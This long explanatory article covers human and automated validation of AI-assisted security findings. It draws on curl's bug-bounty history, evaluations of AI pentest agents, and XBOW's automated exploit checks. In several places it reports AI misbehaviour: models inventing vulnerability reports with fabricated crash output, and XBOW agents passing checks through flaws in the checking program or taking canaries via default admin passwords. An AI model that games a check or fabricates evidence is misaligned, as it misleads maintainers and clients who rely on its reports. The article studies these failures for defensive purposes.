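# Human validation of AI-assisted security findings: evidence in reports and accountability for results

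## Security findings, evidence and the ways AI assistance makes them wrong

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to breach a system's security in order to find its weaknesses. The system's owner and the testers first agree on the scope, which defines the machines and applications the testers may attack, by what means and for how long. Afterwards, the testers give the owner a report made up mostly of findings. A finding is a claim that a particular system has a particular weakness, with certain consequences. Independent researchers make the same kind of claim when they report a flaw to a software project, or to a company that pays for such reports under a "bug bounty" programme.

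Testers and bug hunters now use AI systems to look for weaknesses, run tests and write up the results. This saves them a good deal of work, but it also means that a complete report, with a title, a severity rating and a script that looks as if it would run, can describe a flaw that does not exist. False alarms existed long before language models. Static-analysis tools, which inspect source code without running it, often have false-positive rates above 50% on real projects, according to studies cited in *Memoir* (2026). Engineers have learned to doubt those alarms, which look like machine output, but an AI-written false alarm can look like a colleague's work.

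### From suspicion to repair

In an invented online shop, a customer logs in and opens an invoice at a web address that ends in 1041. A tester notices the number and wonders whether changing it to 1042 would show her somebody else's invoice. At this point she has a candidate finding, which is a suspected weakness that nobody has confirmed.

She began by mapping the application. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) watched ten professionals attack a university network of about 8,000 machines. All ten also began with mapping, scanning for live machines and services before they tried to break into any. An AI system can do much of this work. It can crawl the pages, list every value a visitor can change, read the source code if the client supplies it, and identify the invoice number as worth testing.

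The tester then logs in as customer A and requests an invoice that belongs to customer B. Her request is a proof of concept, meaning a request, script or procedure meant to show that a weakness can be exploited. It may itself be wrong, perhaps because her browser still held B's login from an hour ago. She therefore attempts reproduction, which means repeating the demonstration from a known starting state, here two new accounts with one invoice in each, and looking for the same result. Validation is the wider job of establishing that the candidate is real, within scope and correctly described. A model may write the script, run it and interpret the answer. The human validator is the competent person who checks the finding and takes responsibility for the result, while an automated validator is a program that tests whether a claimed exploit has the claimed effect.

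The tester next rates the finding's severity and writes its entry in the report, and AI tools are available for both tasks. The rating is either a word, from "informational" to "critical", or a number from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Two kinds of record matter at this stage. Provenance records which person, tool or model produced each piece of evidence, when and how. Sign-off records that a named person accepts responsibility for a finding or for the whole report.

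Without a record of where findings came from, a reader may be unable to explain an inconsistency in a report. For *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, Carettoni and Trummer bought tests from two commercial AI services, Aikido and XBOW, on behalf of the security consultancy Doyensec. In one of XBOW's reports, the total in the introduction was five lower than the number of findings in the table below it. Carettoni and Trummer could not tell whether the software had miscounted or whether a person or an AI system had added findings afterwards.

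The last step is repair. The shop's developers add a check on who owns an invoice, and the tester reruns her proof of concept to confirm that it now fails. AI can propose the fix and automate the retest. But the retest can mislead anyone who skipped reproduction, because a script that never worked will also fail after the repair, making it look as if the fix worked.

An AI-assisted finding is any finding that an AI system helped to discover, test, rate or write up. These range from findings that a person discovered and a model only copyedited to claims that no person examined before the client read them.

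### Scanners, assistants and agents

A vulnerability scanner works through a stored list of probes and compares each response with a stored pattern, so an engineer who doubts an alarm can trace it to the rule that raised it. False-alarm rates vary widely between scanners. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a trial on 249 web requests, 75 of them harmless. The scanner ZAP raised an alarm on about 75% of the harmless requests, while two other scanners, Burp and sqlmap, raised none. Language models in the same trial had false-alarm rates of 28% to 40%. But sqlmap looks for only one kind of attack, the insertion of database commands known as SQL injection, and it caught only 17 of the 117 attacks in the set.

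A language model used as an assistant works from what the tester pastes into it. It may explain an error message or suggest a payload (the input that carries the attack), but the tester runs the command and reads the output. She has therefore seen every observation that ends up in the report, though she may have accepted the model's interpretation of it.

An agent can gather evidence that an assistant never could, because a program around the model executes the commands it generates, feeds back the output, and repeats the cycle for minutes or hours. ARTEMIS, the agent that Lin and colleagues built for their study, has a supervising model that hands tasks to sub-agents, and a triage module that checks whether each finding is relevant and reproducible before the system submits it. An agent can also gather the wrong evidence. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025)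 describes an agent that tried to confirm a flaw by reading the target's password file, but read the one on its own machine because of a misplaced quotation mark.

### Four claims in one finding

In writing up the invoice finding, the tester makes four claims: the weakness exists, an attacker can reach it, exploiting it causes the stated harm, and the severity rating is right. Each claim needs separate evidence, and AI systems get each one wrong in a different way. Readers, however, tend to accept or reject all four together.

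The simplest error about whether a flaw exists is to assign a known flaw to software that does not have it. Public catalogues list flaws by product and version, and *Agentic AI Pen Testing* (Kaplan, 2026) describes models that match an entry to the wrong version or product family because a banner or web address looked similar. (Kaplan runs Synack, which sells testing with human validation, so he has an interest in the point.) Carettoni and Trummer encountered a subtler error. Aikido reported a high-severity flaw that would let an attacker hijack an application's emailed login links by tampering with the Host header, a field in a web request. Such an attack is plausible in general, but this application never used the Host header to build those links.

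Reach depends on what stands between the attacker and the weak spot. Kaplan lists error pages and redirects that a tool mistakes for proof that an attack got through. ARTEMIS made this mistake when it tried default passwords on a login page, received the web's standard "200 OK" response, and reported a successful login. The login had failed, and the server had sent it back to the login page. A person using a browser would have seen the login form again and recognised the failure. The same mistake is easy to make with source code, because a dangerous function may sit behind a disabled feature or receive only input that another part of the program has already cleaned.

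A flaw can be real and reachable and still not do what the report claims. One XBOW finding showed the kind of request attackers use to get out of a web directory and read a server's password file. Carettoni and Trummer checked and found that the request gave no such access, and that the application had only printed an error message disclosing a file path. Sims makes the same general point in *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them*, explaining that input a page echoes back is not cross-site scripting, an attack that runs the attacker's code in a visitor's browser, until somebody shows the code running.

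The commercial tools did worst at rating severity, which depends on how valuable the data are and who could access them. That information is often not in the application. Aikido rated a photo gallery leak "high" because it exposed an image's path, title and number. The reviewers lowered the rating to "medium" because these details were not sensitive and gave no further access. The same leak from a hospital's archive might deserve the original rating.

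### What a flag is worth

Suppose a test produces 1,000 candidate findings, of which 20 are real, and a tool flags 90% of the real ones and 5% of the other 980. The tool reports 18 real flaws and 49 false positives, which are reported weaknesses that do not exist or cannot have the stated effect. It also leaves 2 false negatives, which are real weaknesses that the test or a later check missed or threw out. Precision, the share of reported findings that are real, is 18 out of 67, or about 27%, so a developer who picks a finding from this report at random will probably waste her time.

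Now let 200 of the 1,000 be real and leave the tool alone.

| Real flaws among 1,000 candidates | Reported, real | Reported, false | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 2 | 27% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 20 | 82% |

Precision triples although the tool has not improved at all. In symbols, if *r* is the share of candidates that are real, *d* the share of real ones that the tool flags and *f* the share of the others that it flags, then

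precision = *dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

When *r* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Doctors see the same effect when they screen for rare diseases, and Dolan-Gavitt applies that comparison to flaws found by AI.

Published test scores can therefore overstate a tool's precision on a well-kept application, where real flaws are scarce. The OWASP Benchmark, a standard set of small test programs, contains 1,415 vulnerable cases and 1,325 safe ones by the count in *QASecClaw* (2026). The imaginary tool would score a precision of about 95% on that mixture, but a buyer would get much lower precision on a well-kept application.

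The 5% false-positive rate in the example is not especially high. *ABSENTIA* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to inspect web applications, and reports its false-positive rates for nine kinds of flaw in a Python version of the benchmark. With Claude Sonnet-5, the tool flagged none of the safe cases for SQL injection and 3% for one other category. Rates for the remaining seven ranged from 9% to 46%. With MiniMax-2.5, eight of the nine rates were higher, and the largest gap was 60% compared with Claude Sonnet-5's 10%. Each rate therefore applies only to one model in one set-up. According to the paper, the rates come from artificial programs because measuring false positives requires cases known to be safe, which real applications do not provide.

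A second check raises precision but misses more real flaws. If the 67 reported findings go through another test with the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate, about 16 real and 2 or 3 false findings remain, a precision near 87%. The two checks together miss about 4 of the 20 real flaws, while the tool alone missed 2. These figures assume that the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first. If the same model reads the same misleading error page twice, it may well make the same mistake twice, and the calculated gain in precision would not occur.

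### Good prose and stated confidence

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it appears more often when the claim is true than when it is false. In the example, the tool's flag appears 18 times as often on a real flaw as on a false one, and precision is still only 27%. Fluent writing used to be some evidence that a reported flaw was real, because a person who could describe a flaw in precise technical language had usually understood it. A language model writes equally well about real and nonexistent flaws, so a reader who knows that a model may have written a report should give its fluency little weight. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, learned this from a series of well-written but worthless reports.

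A line such as "confidence: high" adds no evidence to a finding unless somebody has counted how often findings with that label turned out to be real. Such a count is possible, and a vendor who published one would provide useful evidence.

A finding can be real even if its report is badly written. Carettoni and Trummer confirmed one Aikido finding whose reproduction steps did not work and another whose description they called "really vague". The false Host-header report, by contrast, had a specific title, a named mechanism and a frightening consequence. Reading the application's code and, where possible, running the attack settled each case. One XBOW finding took 62 minutes to check, and a later one with the same underlying cause took 15.

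### Error rates in recent evaluations

Carettoni and Trummer's comparison is the most useful of the published evaluations for a buyer, because the reviewers checked every finding by hand. They picked two open-source web applications at random from a list of 442, a feedback site (Fider) and a photo gallery (Photoview), and ran Aikido and XBOW on each in March and April 2026. The two services reported 83 findings, of which only 3 were false, 2 from Aikido and 1 from XBOW, for a precision of 96%. The reviewers disagreed with the severity of 25 of the 80 true findings, and the service had overstated it in 23 of those. So 55 of the 83 findings, about two thirds, were both real and rated at the right severity.

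Aikido paid for the study, though Carettoni and Trummer say the company took no part in collecting or presenting the results. I think the study's definition of "true" matters more than who paid for it.

The reviewers counted a finding as true if the weakness was real, and marked it "informational" if the weakness was harmless. They downgraded 11 findings to that level. A client who also counted those 11 as false alarms would calculate a precision of 83%.

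Lin and colleagues got lower figures when they tested mid-2025 models on a live network. The share of valid submissions ranged from 55% to 82% across the agents, while eight of the ten professionals submitted nothing invalid. In total, 27 of the agents' 41 findings were valid, compared with 69 of the professionals' 71. These are small numbers, and each professional had about ten hours, whereas a normal engagement lasts a week or two. Newer models have also long since surpassed the ones tested.

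*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) scored agents against a list of 108 flaws that experts had identified in three deliberately vulnerable applications. Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, reached a precision of 81%. The published differences imply about 95% for Strix and about 70% for PentAGI, two other agents. All three ran on Claude Sonnet models. Most of the researchers work for Ethiack, a security vendor. Their method counts any finding that matches nothing on the list as false, so a real flaw that the experts had missed would lower an agent's score until someone reviewed it.

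### The clean report

Precision does not measure what a test missed. A tool that reports one real flaw and overlooks nineteen has a precision of 100%. Many clients commission a test hoping for a short report, then rely on it to launch a product or reassure a customer. For them, a false negative can do more harm than a false alarm that wastes an afternoon, because nobody looks for a weakness that the report omits.

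Conde and colleagues found many false negatives in every set-up they tried, and no agent found all the known flaws in a single run. Strix was cautious and missed more flaws as a result. Its recall, the share of real flaws it found, was about 19 percentage points below Claude Code's. Pooling three runs nearly doubled Strix's recall, and its reports still contained fairly few false positives. Pooling PentAGI's runs on the same model added many false positives and markedly reduced precision, so repeated runs are worthwhile only with some tools.

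Carettoni and Trummer chose not to measure missed flaws because nobody knows how many a real application contains. The overlap between the two services gives a rough idea of how many each missed. In *Aikido vs XBOW*, published by Aikido, Frelas counts 3 matching findings on Fider and 4 on Photoview. If all of those were real, the services together found 38 real weaknesses on Fider, of which Aikido reported 17 and XBOW 24. On Photoview they found 35, of which XBOW reported 7. A client who had bought only one of the tests would not have learned about the weaknesses that only the other found.

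People miss things too. On the university network, ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers would not open its page. But eight of the ten professionals found a flaw that let them run commands on a Windows machine through a remote-control tool called TinyPilot. ARTEMIS examined the same tool but submitted only some minor configuration faults before moving on. Those faults were real, and a reader of its report would have assumed that someone had checked TinyPilot.

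A clean result therefore means little without a record of what the testers tried and from which accounts. XBOW's service could use only one account per test at the time, and its support staff recommended using an administrator account. In the invented shop, an administrator is allowed to read every invoice, so a test from that account alone could not show that customers can read each other's invoices.

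## curl: the cost of unproven AI-written vulnerability reports

Open-source maintainers receive many vulnerability findings from strangers and have to work out for themselves which ones are real, whereas a client who has paid for a penetration test can ask the tester to explain a doubtful finding. The maintainers of curl, which runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, have had more of this work than most. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has described it publicly since early 2024.

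### The bounty, 2019 to 2026

curl opened its bug bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform where companies and software projects receive and pay for vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2019), in *the curl hackerone bug bounty*, offered up to $2,000 for a flaw. Rewards later ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier (2026) in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of Stenberg's talk at the FOSDEM conference.

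The bounty worked well for years. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In those years, somewhat more than 15% of submissions turned out to be vulnerabilities. Stenberg first complained about AI-written reports in January 2024, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, which said that rubbish reports had never been a big problem before. The share of submissions that were vulnerabilities began to fall slowly in the second half of 2024, and from the start of 2025 it was below 5%.

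Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) put genuine vulnerabilities at about 5% of that year's submissions and "AI slop", his term for worthless reports that a model had plainly written, at about 20%. The remaining three quarters were neither. He suspected that AI had misled many of those reporters too, but he could not tell which, so the 5% figure does not mean that AI invented the other 95%.

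Some failed reports also describe real bugs that have no effect on security. In the week of 16 January 2026, the project received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs and took a good while to deal with, but none identified a vulnerability, Stenberg wrote in his weekly email, *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*. The project had by then received twenty submissions that year, but his assessment covered only these seven. The project stopped payments at the end of the month.

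### The HTTP/3 report of May 2025

On 4 May 2025, a HackerOne user called evilginx sent the curl project a "Penetration Testing Report" about HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. HTTP/3 carries several streams of data over one connection. In *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, evilginx (2025) claimed that a malicious server could tell curl that streams 3 and 7 depended on each other. This loop would supposedly corrupt curl's memory, crash the program and perhaps let the attacker run code on the user's machine.

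The report's evidence looked thorough. It included a patch for a server library, the malicious server's code, a script to launch the attack against curl 8.13.0, a rule for detecting the attack on a network, and instructions for GDB, a debugger that stops a program and shows the contents of its memory. The debugger output placed the crash in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame` and showed a processor register holding a row of bytes that stand for the letter A, the same bytes the malicious server had sent.

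But curl contains no such function, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg told the FOSDEM audience that he had been inexperienced with such reports and had "wasted far too much time" on this one, though he did not say how many hours. The project closed the report as not applicable, and HackerOne published it the day it was written.

Looking up the function name takes a minute and is enough to discredit the crash output. But a reporter can misname a function and still have found a real crash, so a conscientious maintainer also has to check whether such a loop could do harm in the code that curl actually uses.

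In hindsight, the document had other weak points. The crash appears under the heading "Expected Output" as something that should happen, with no statement that the reporter saw it happen. The patch identifies its file versions as 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, which look like placeholders. In the published copy, no name follows the words "Prepared by". But a more careful forger could have fixed all of this in a few minutes. The missing evidence was a record of an actual run, with the exact build of curl and the unedited output, which a maintainer could have compared with her own run.

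### Cheap to write, expensive to refute

Finding something to report used to take time and skill, which limited the number of reports. Now anyone can ask a model to find a security problem in curl and make it sound alarming, but checking the reports has not become correspondingly easier. The security team had seven members in July 2025, and each report occupied three or four of them for 30 minutes to three hours each. One false report therefore took between an hour and a half and twelve hours of work. Eight had arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote, which meant at least twelve hours of work. Some of his colleagues have only about three hours a week for curl, so a single false report can use up all of that time.

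The falling share of real vulnerabilities multiplied this cost. At a confirmation rate of 15%, the team handles between five and six unsuccessful reports for every vulnerability. At 5% it handles nineteen. Even if each takes only an hour and a half, the time spent on unsuccessful reports rises from about 9 hours per vulnerability to about 29. (Some of those hours still lead to an ordinary bug fix.)

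For the reporter, by contrast, the average submission is worth $25 if one report in twenty earns the minimum reward of $500. That is decent pay for a few minutes with a chatbot. Someone who reports invented vulnerabilities should expect to earn less, but also loses almost nothing when a report is rejected.

Asking the reporter for clarification can add to the maintainer's work. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg described reporters who pass his question to a model and send back its apology along with more text, so that the maintainer ends up talking to a bot through a person. The reports have also grown longer. One that Stenberg mentions in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025* was 736 lines long.

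The project had no comparable trouble with proposed code changes, although other projects did. About 200 automated jobs build and test each change, and maintainers don't need to look at it until the jobs pass. Vulnerability reports reached the security team without any similar screening.

### Declarations, bans and public ridicule

Stenberg first tried adding a question to the submission form that required reporters to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four reporters answered truthfully, and then people stopped admitting it.

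Honest disclosure helps. In his post on *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Muffett quotes Stenberg on a reporter who volunteered that he had used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Knowing this, the maintainers closed the report quickly. But other reporters could learn from this to hide their use of AI. Disclosure also reveals little about what anyone checked. In a report about curl's WebSocket code, one reporter disclosed AI assistance and stated that manual testing had verified every technical detail, but conceded in the same paragraph that the code checks the size of the data before the supposedly unchecked copy.

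By autumn 2026, asking reporters whether they had used AI was no longer very useful, because all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent. A more useful form would ask which version the reporter tested, what they ran and what happened.

The project also banned offenders, which it first threatened to do in May 2025, according to It's FOSS's *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (2026). But a banned user could open a new account the following week. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation score when a project closes a report as not applicable, but this penalty matters mainly to established researchers and hardly at all to a user with a new account.

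HackerOne's penalty depended on a report's outcome, regardless of whether AI had written it. The platform also accepted findings from AI systems such as XBOW's. The compulsory declaration was curl's own rule. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg explained that he wanted a platform with features including a minimum account age, limits on how often one person can submit, labels for AI slop, and publication of every report, including invalid ones, once the team has dealt with it. The first two would make a throwaway account less useful, which a declaration cannot do.

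Public ridicule deterred some reporters, but too few to end the problem. One reporter told Stenberg that his mockery had ruined their professional life. Stenberg thought this was exaggerated, since he knew the person only by an alias, but he conceded that such a reporter might be a teenager who had made one mistake. He still defended the ridicule, arguing that nobody should report a flaw without understanding it and being able to reproduce it. Publishing the bad reports without mocking the reporters would teach the same lesson.

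Some people suggested charging a fee for each submission and refunding it if the report was sound. Stenberg declined because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

### After the money stopped

Removing the reward was the strongest measure, but its effect is hard to judge. On 4 February 2026, Stenberg said that early data suggested it might make little difference. Eight days later, in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, he reported that submissions had fallen, though some AI slop had already reached the new inbox. By the end of the month, the flow had "dried out substantially".

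The project had also moved its vulnerability reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub on the day the bounty ended. Some reporters may not have found the new address. GitHub's system could not label AI slop or publish invalid reports, so the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a reward. In *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, Stenberg said only that the amount of slop "may" have dropped. No reporter had complained about the lack of a reward.

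Then the number of reports rose sharply and, unexpectedly, so did their quality. *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* reported that the rate was a little over double that of 2025 and that more than twenty other open-source projects had told Stenberg they saw the same trend. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to about 15 or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarizes his post. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day.

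These reports were harder on the team than the false ones had been, because a real flaw requires a fix, an advisory and a search for the version that introduced it. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg describes spending almost all his days on them and worrying about his colleagues' health. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In a post collected with *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg called the break possibly their best decision in a long while. In late October, the maintainers began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public, hoping that outsiders would share the work.

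By November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. The 22 due for the October release included the first high-severity vulnerability in three years.

### Scans by AI tools, and what the maintainers upheld

Stenberg has never opposed using AI to look for flaws. He told the FOSDEM audience that AI tools had found more than 100 bugs in curl that compilers, older analysers, human audits and years of automated testing had missed. The tools can detect, for example, a comment that doesn't match what the code does. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the total had grown to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and that probably a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities. Most of the findings came from AISLE, ZeroPath and Codex Security. Stenberg added that a capable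 person still has to decide whether each one is real and important.

That post is mainly about a scan with Mythos, a model that Anthropic, an AI company, at first withheld from general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. Someone with access ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the project a report on 6 May listing five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to the report's note on method, the system had rechecked each candidate finding by reading the source code. The security team spent several hours on the five and confirmed one as a low-severity vulnerability and another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour as a known limitation.

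Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing, at least for curl. But he also observed that earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs. Precision falls when few flaws remain, so one well-maintained project is a poor basis for ranking models. The same report described about twenty further bugs, with hardly any false positives.

A larger test followed in November. The project had enrolled in OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source software, and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, each with its own report and proof of concept. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers confirmed five.

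| Maintainers' verdict | Mythos scan, May 2026 | OSS-Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Upheld as vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or wrong | 3 | 4 |

Precision was thus 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting all real faults. The project had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered the 11% figure. One of the four remaining claims had the facts backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the weakness the claim described.

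### AI, payment and missing checks

The bounty had run for more than five years before the decline, so payment alone did not ruin it. Payment combined with AI does not fully explain the decline either. Ruby, Node and Rails, three other open-source projects, also paid for reports through HackerOne, and their report counts stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose. Stenberg still suspects that money was a large part of the explanation, but admits he does not know why curl suffered more. The reward may well have attracted the least careful reporters, but it was not needed to attract reports in general, since the number of reports doubled after it ended.

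AI use is an even weaker explanation for false reports. Nearly everyone who reported to curl in 2026 used AI, yet the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to its old level. Stenberg wrote in the autumn that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. The models improved during the same months and may have made fewer things up, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that reporters became more careful. Reporters also began to include working proofs of concept. Producing one used to be among the hardest parts of their job and now takes "a prompt or two".

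The HTTP/3 report is the clearest example of what checking can catch. Anyone who followed its instructions and tried to stop the program at the named function would have found that the function did not exist. That check would have worked regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the report or whether there was a reward.

However, running the attack would not have caught most of the OSS-Scanner's mistakes, because those 36 bugs were real but were not vulnerabilities. People make the same mistake, since about 43% of the other vulnerability reports in 2026 also described ordinary bugs. Stenberg describes reports in which a model has found a strange sequence of curl's options that produces an unexpected result. The proof of concept works, but a real application is unlikely to use that sequence, because the fault would appear every time and its developers would notice at once. To reject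 such a claim, a maintainer has to know how people use the software, which the proof of concept does not show.

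## XBOW: automated checks that an exploit works

The curl maintainers had to check each report by hand. XBOW, a company that sells penetration tests run by AI agents, tries to do much of that checking with ordinary software before a client sees any findings. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an AI researcher at XBOW and a professor at New York University, explained the method at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, in a talk whose title included the phrase "zero false positives".

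### Why the model does not judge its own finding

The argument depends on precision falling when real flaws are rare. Dolan-Gavitt gave the example of a test that is right 99% of the time for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Likewise, if a model judged equally rare flaws with 99% accuracy, only about 1% of the flaws it reported would be real.

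Repeated attempts increase the number of false claims that get approved. In one project, XBOW attacked each application 100 times for each of up to four kinds of flaw. If it tested 1,000 applications for all four kinds, and 1% of attempts ended in a false claim, there would be 4,000 false claims. A judge that wrongly approved 5% of them would let 200 through.

XBOW therefore has the agent look for a flaw, build an exploit and submit evidence in a prescribed form. A separate program, with no AI in it, then uses that evidence to test whether the exploit works, and its verdict does not depend on the agent's own assessment. For cross-site scripting, the agent supplies a web address, and the program opens it in a browser to see whether the attacker's code runs on the expected site.

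The agent's flexibility is still useful in this arrangement. An older scanner sends fixed probes, but an agent can work out how to produce the required evidence in an unusual application, such as one that expects encoded input.

Dolan-Gavitt allowed that models might one day be able to check their own findings. He pointed out that Google and OpenAI had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that verified their own work. Models have improved a great deal since then. But the arithmetic applies to any judge, including a human, so a better model helps only if it approves fewer false claims.

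### A delayed response and a stolen file

An agent may report SQL injection after getting only an odd error message. XBOW's program takes two requests from the agent, one that should make the database pause for one second and one that should make it pause for five. The program then sends both requests itself and times the responses. The second response should take about four seconds longer than the first if the inserted commands reach the database, and about the same time if they don't.

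A busy server can delay any single response by a few seconds, so one request would not be enough. With a pair of requests, the server is less likely to delay the right one by the right amount by chance. The evidence is still indirect because the program measures a delay and infers that the database caused it. Dolan-Gavitt classed such checks as "heuristic" and said they had somewhat higher false-positive rates than his other checks.

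For a flaw that lets an attacker read files on a server, he described a loose check and a strict one. The loose check passes if a request returns the server's password file, which has a standard name and looks much the same on every Linux machine. A page that only displays an example of such a file could pass. The strict check requires a script that takes any file name and returns that file from the server. The example page would fail this check, but so might a real flaw that exposes only one folder, even one full of customers' records.

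Whoever writes the check has to choose between these errors. The earlier example of 1,000 candidates, 20 of them real flaws, can illustrate this with invented numbers. A loose check that passes 19 of the real flaws and 1% of the other candidates reports about 29 findings, about a third of them false. A strict check that passes 14 real flaws and nothing else has a precision of 100%, but it rejects six real flaws, and the client never learns about them. Dolan-Gavitt's slides do not include the number of real flaws XBOW's checks rejected, so the trade-off behind its low false-positive rate is unknown.

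### Canaries

A canary is a secret value that a tester plants where an attacker should not be able to read it, such as a file on the server, a database record or a page reserved for administrators. XBOW uses long random strings as canaries. If the agent returns the string, it has gained access that it was not supposed to have.

A recovered canary is much stronger evidence than a plausible response. A language model can write a convincing password file from memory, but it cannot write a random string it has never seen. A standard random identifier has 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so even billions of guesses would almost certainly fail. A canary would also have exposed the error of the agent that read the password file on its own machine, because the string would not have been on that machine.

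The canary string does not show how the agent got it, though. XBOW had to change the default passwords on its test applications because agents were logging in as an administrator and collecting the canary that way. Canaries also work mainly for breaches of confidentiality. For example, an attacker who can delete another customer's order may never see a secret.

A bug hunter cannot plant a file on a stranger's server, so for bug bounties XBOW relied on checks such as the browser test and the timing test. An agent can more easily pass these without a real exploit. Dolan-Gavitt described three occasions on which an agent passed a check without one, each time because of an oversight in the checking program. An agent that makes hundreds of attempts to pass a check will tend to find such oversights, since they are often easier to find than a new vulnerability.

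A few weeks before the talk, Dolan-Gavitt called exploits "hard evidence that the LLM can't fake" in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage. His own examples suggest this is true of canaries but too strong for the other checks.

### Results on open-source applications

XBOW first used the method on a large scale with software from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged programs. It collected about 25 million entries, used a language model to help pick out realistic web applications, then planted canaries in them and attacked them. In the abstract of his talk, Dolan-Gavitt reported more than 200 previously unknown flaws but gave the number of applications tested only as "thousands".

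By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 flaws to the people responsible for the software. Twenty-two had received a number in CVE, the main public catalogue of known flaws, and 154 were waiting for one. (These add up to 176, not 174, and the slides include no explanation for the difference.) XBOW had yet to report about 650 more issues. About one in eight of the reported flaws had been formally recognized outside the company, though many of the others may also have been real. Dolan-Gavitt said that tracking down maintainers and sending them reports was the hardest part to automate, and one project had not replied after 90 days. Until a maintainer or another outsider looks at a finding, XBOW's own check is the only evidence that it is real.

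About 52% of the reported flaws were cross-site scripting, where testing in a browser can show fairly clearly whether an exploit works. One flaw (0.6%) was SQL injection.

### Results on HackerOne

XBOW was next tested on HackerOne, the platform curl used for its bounty, where the company that receives a report decides what to do with it. XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard in June 2025. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, wrote that it also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter.

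NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* counts 285 reported vulnerabilities but gives no outcomes for them. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* covers nearly 1,060 submissions and gives outcome counts that total 1,044.

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged, mostly acknowledged but not resolved | 303 | 29% |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | 15% |
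| Duplicate of another report | 208 | 20% |
| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

Companies had thus accepted 433 reports, or 49% of the 886 they had decided on. A duplicate usually describes a real flaw that somebody else reported first, and counting duplicates as real raises the figure to 72%. The same post claims that the companies confirmed every submission as a real security issue, which is inconsistent with its own numbers.

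The remaining 28% were not all false. "Informative" generally means that a report was of some use but required no action. XBOW explained that many of these reports went to companies whose rules excluded flaws in third-party software, or whole categories such as cache poisoning, in which an attacker makes a site store a bad page and serve it to other visitors. XBOW had written an automated check for cache poisoning, but a finding could pass it, describe a real effect and still be excluded by the company's rules.

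Results also differed a lot between companies. One participant in the Hacker News discussion counted 22 valid reports among 24 closed for Walt Disney, but only 3 among 43 for AT&T. Dolan-Gavitt replied that many rejections were due to the rules of individual programmes. His explanation may be right, but the totals do not show how many rejected reports were technically wrong.

### The people who read the reports first

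XBOW described its agent as needing "no human input" and its findings as fully automated, but its security team reviewed the findings before submission because HackerOne required it. In *Welcome, Hackbots*, HackerOne co-founder Prins set out the platform's rules for AI agents. Human experts had to investigate, validate and confirm every potential vulnerability before submission, and operators were responsible for what their agents did. Prins wrote that agents must not be fully autonomous "yet".

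The HackerOne figures therefore measure the agents, the automated checks and the reviewers together. Judging the checks alone would require knowing how many findings XBOW's staff rejected after they had passed a check. Another participant in the Hacker News discussion asked how many findings the team had reviewed by hand and what share were real, but nobody from XBOW answered in that thread.

The closest available answer comes from XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, he put the false-positive rate at between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw, and stressed that XBOW had validated every bug it sent to HackerOne. This is the company's own estimate, given without the underlying counts, and it is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "zero" false positives. The human review was also imperfect, since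 XBOW's own team withdrew most of the 36 reports that ended up as "not applicable".

### Which flaws have a reliable check

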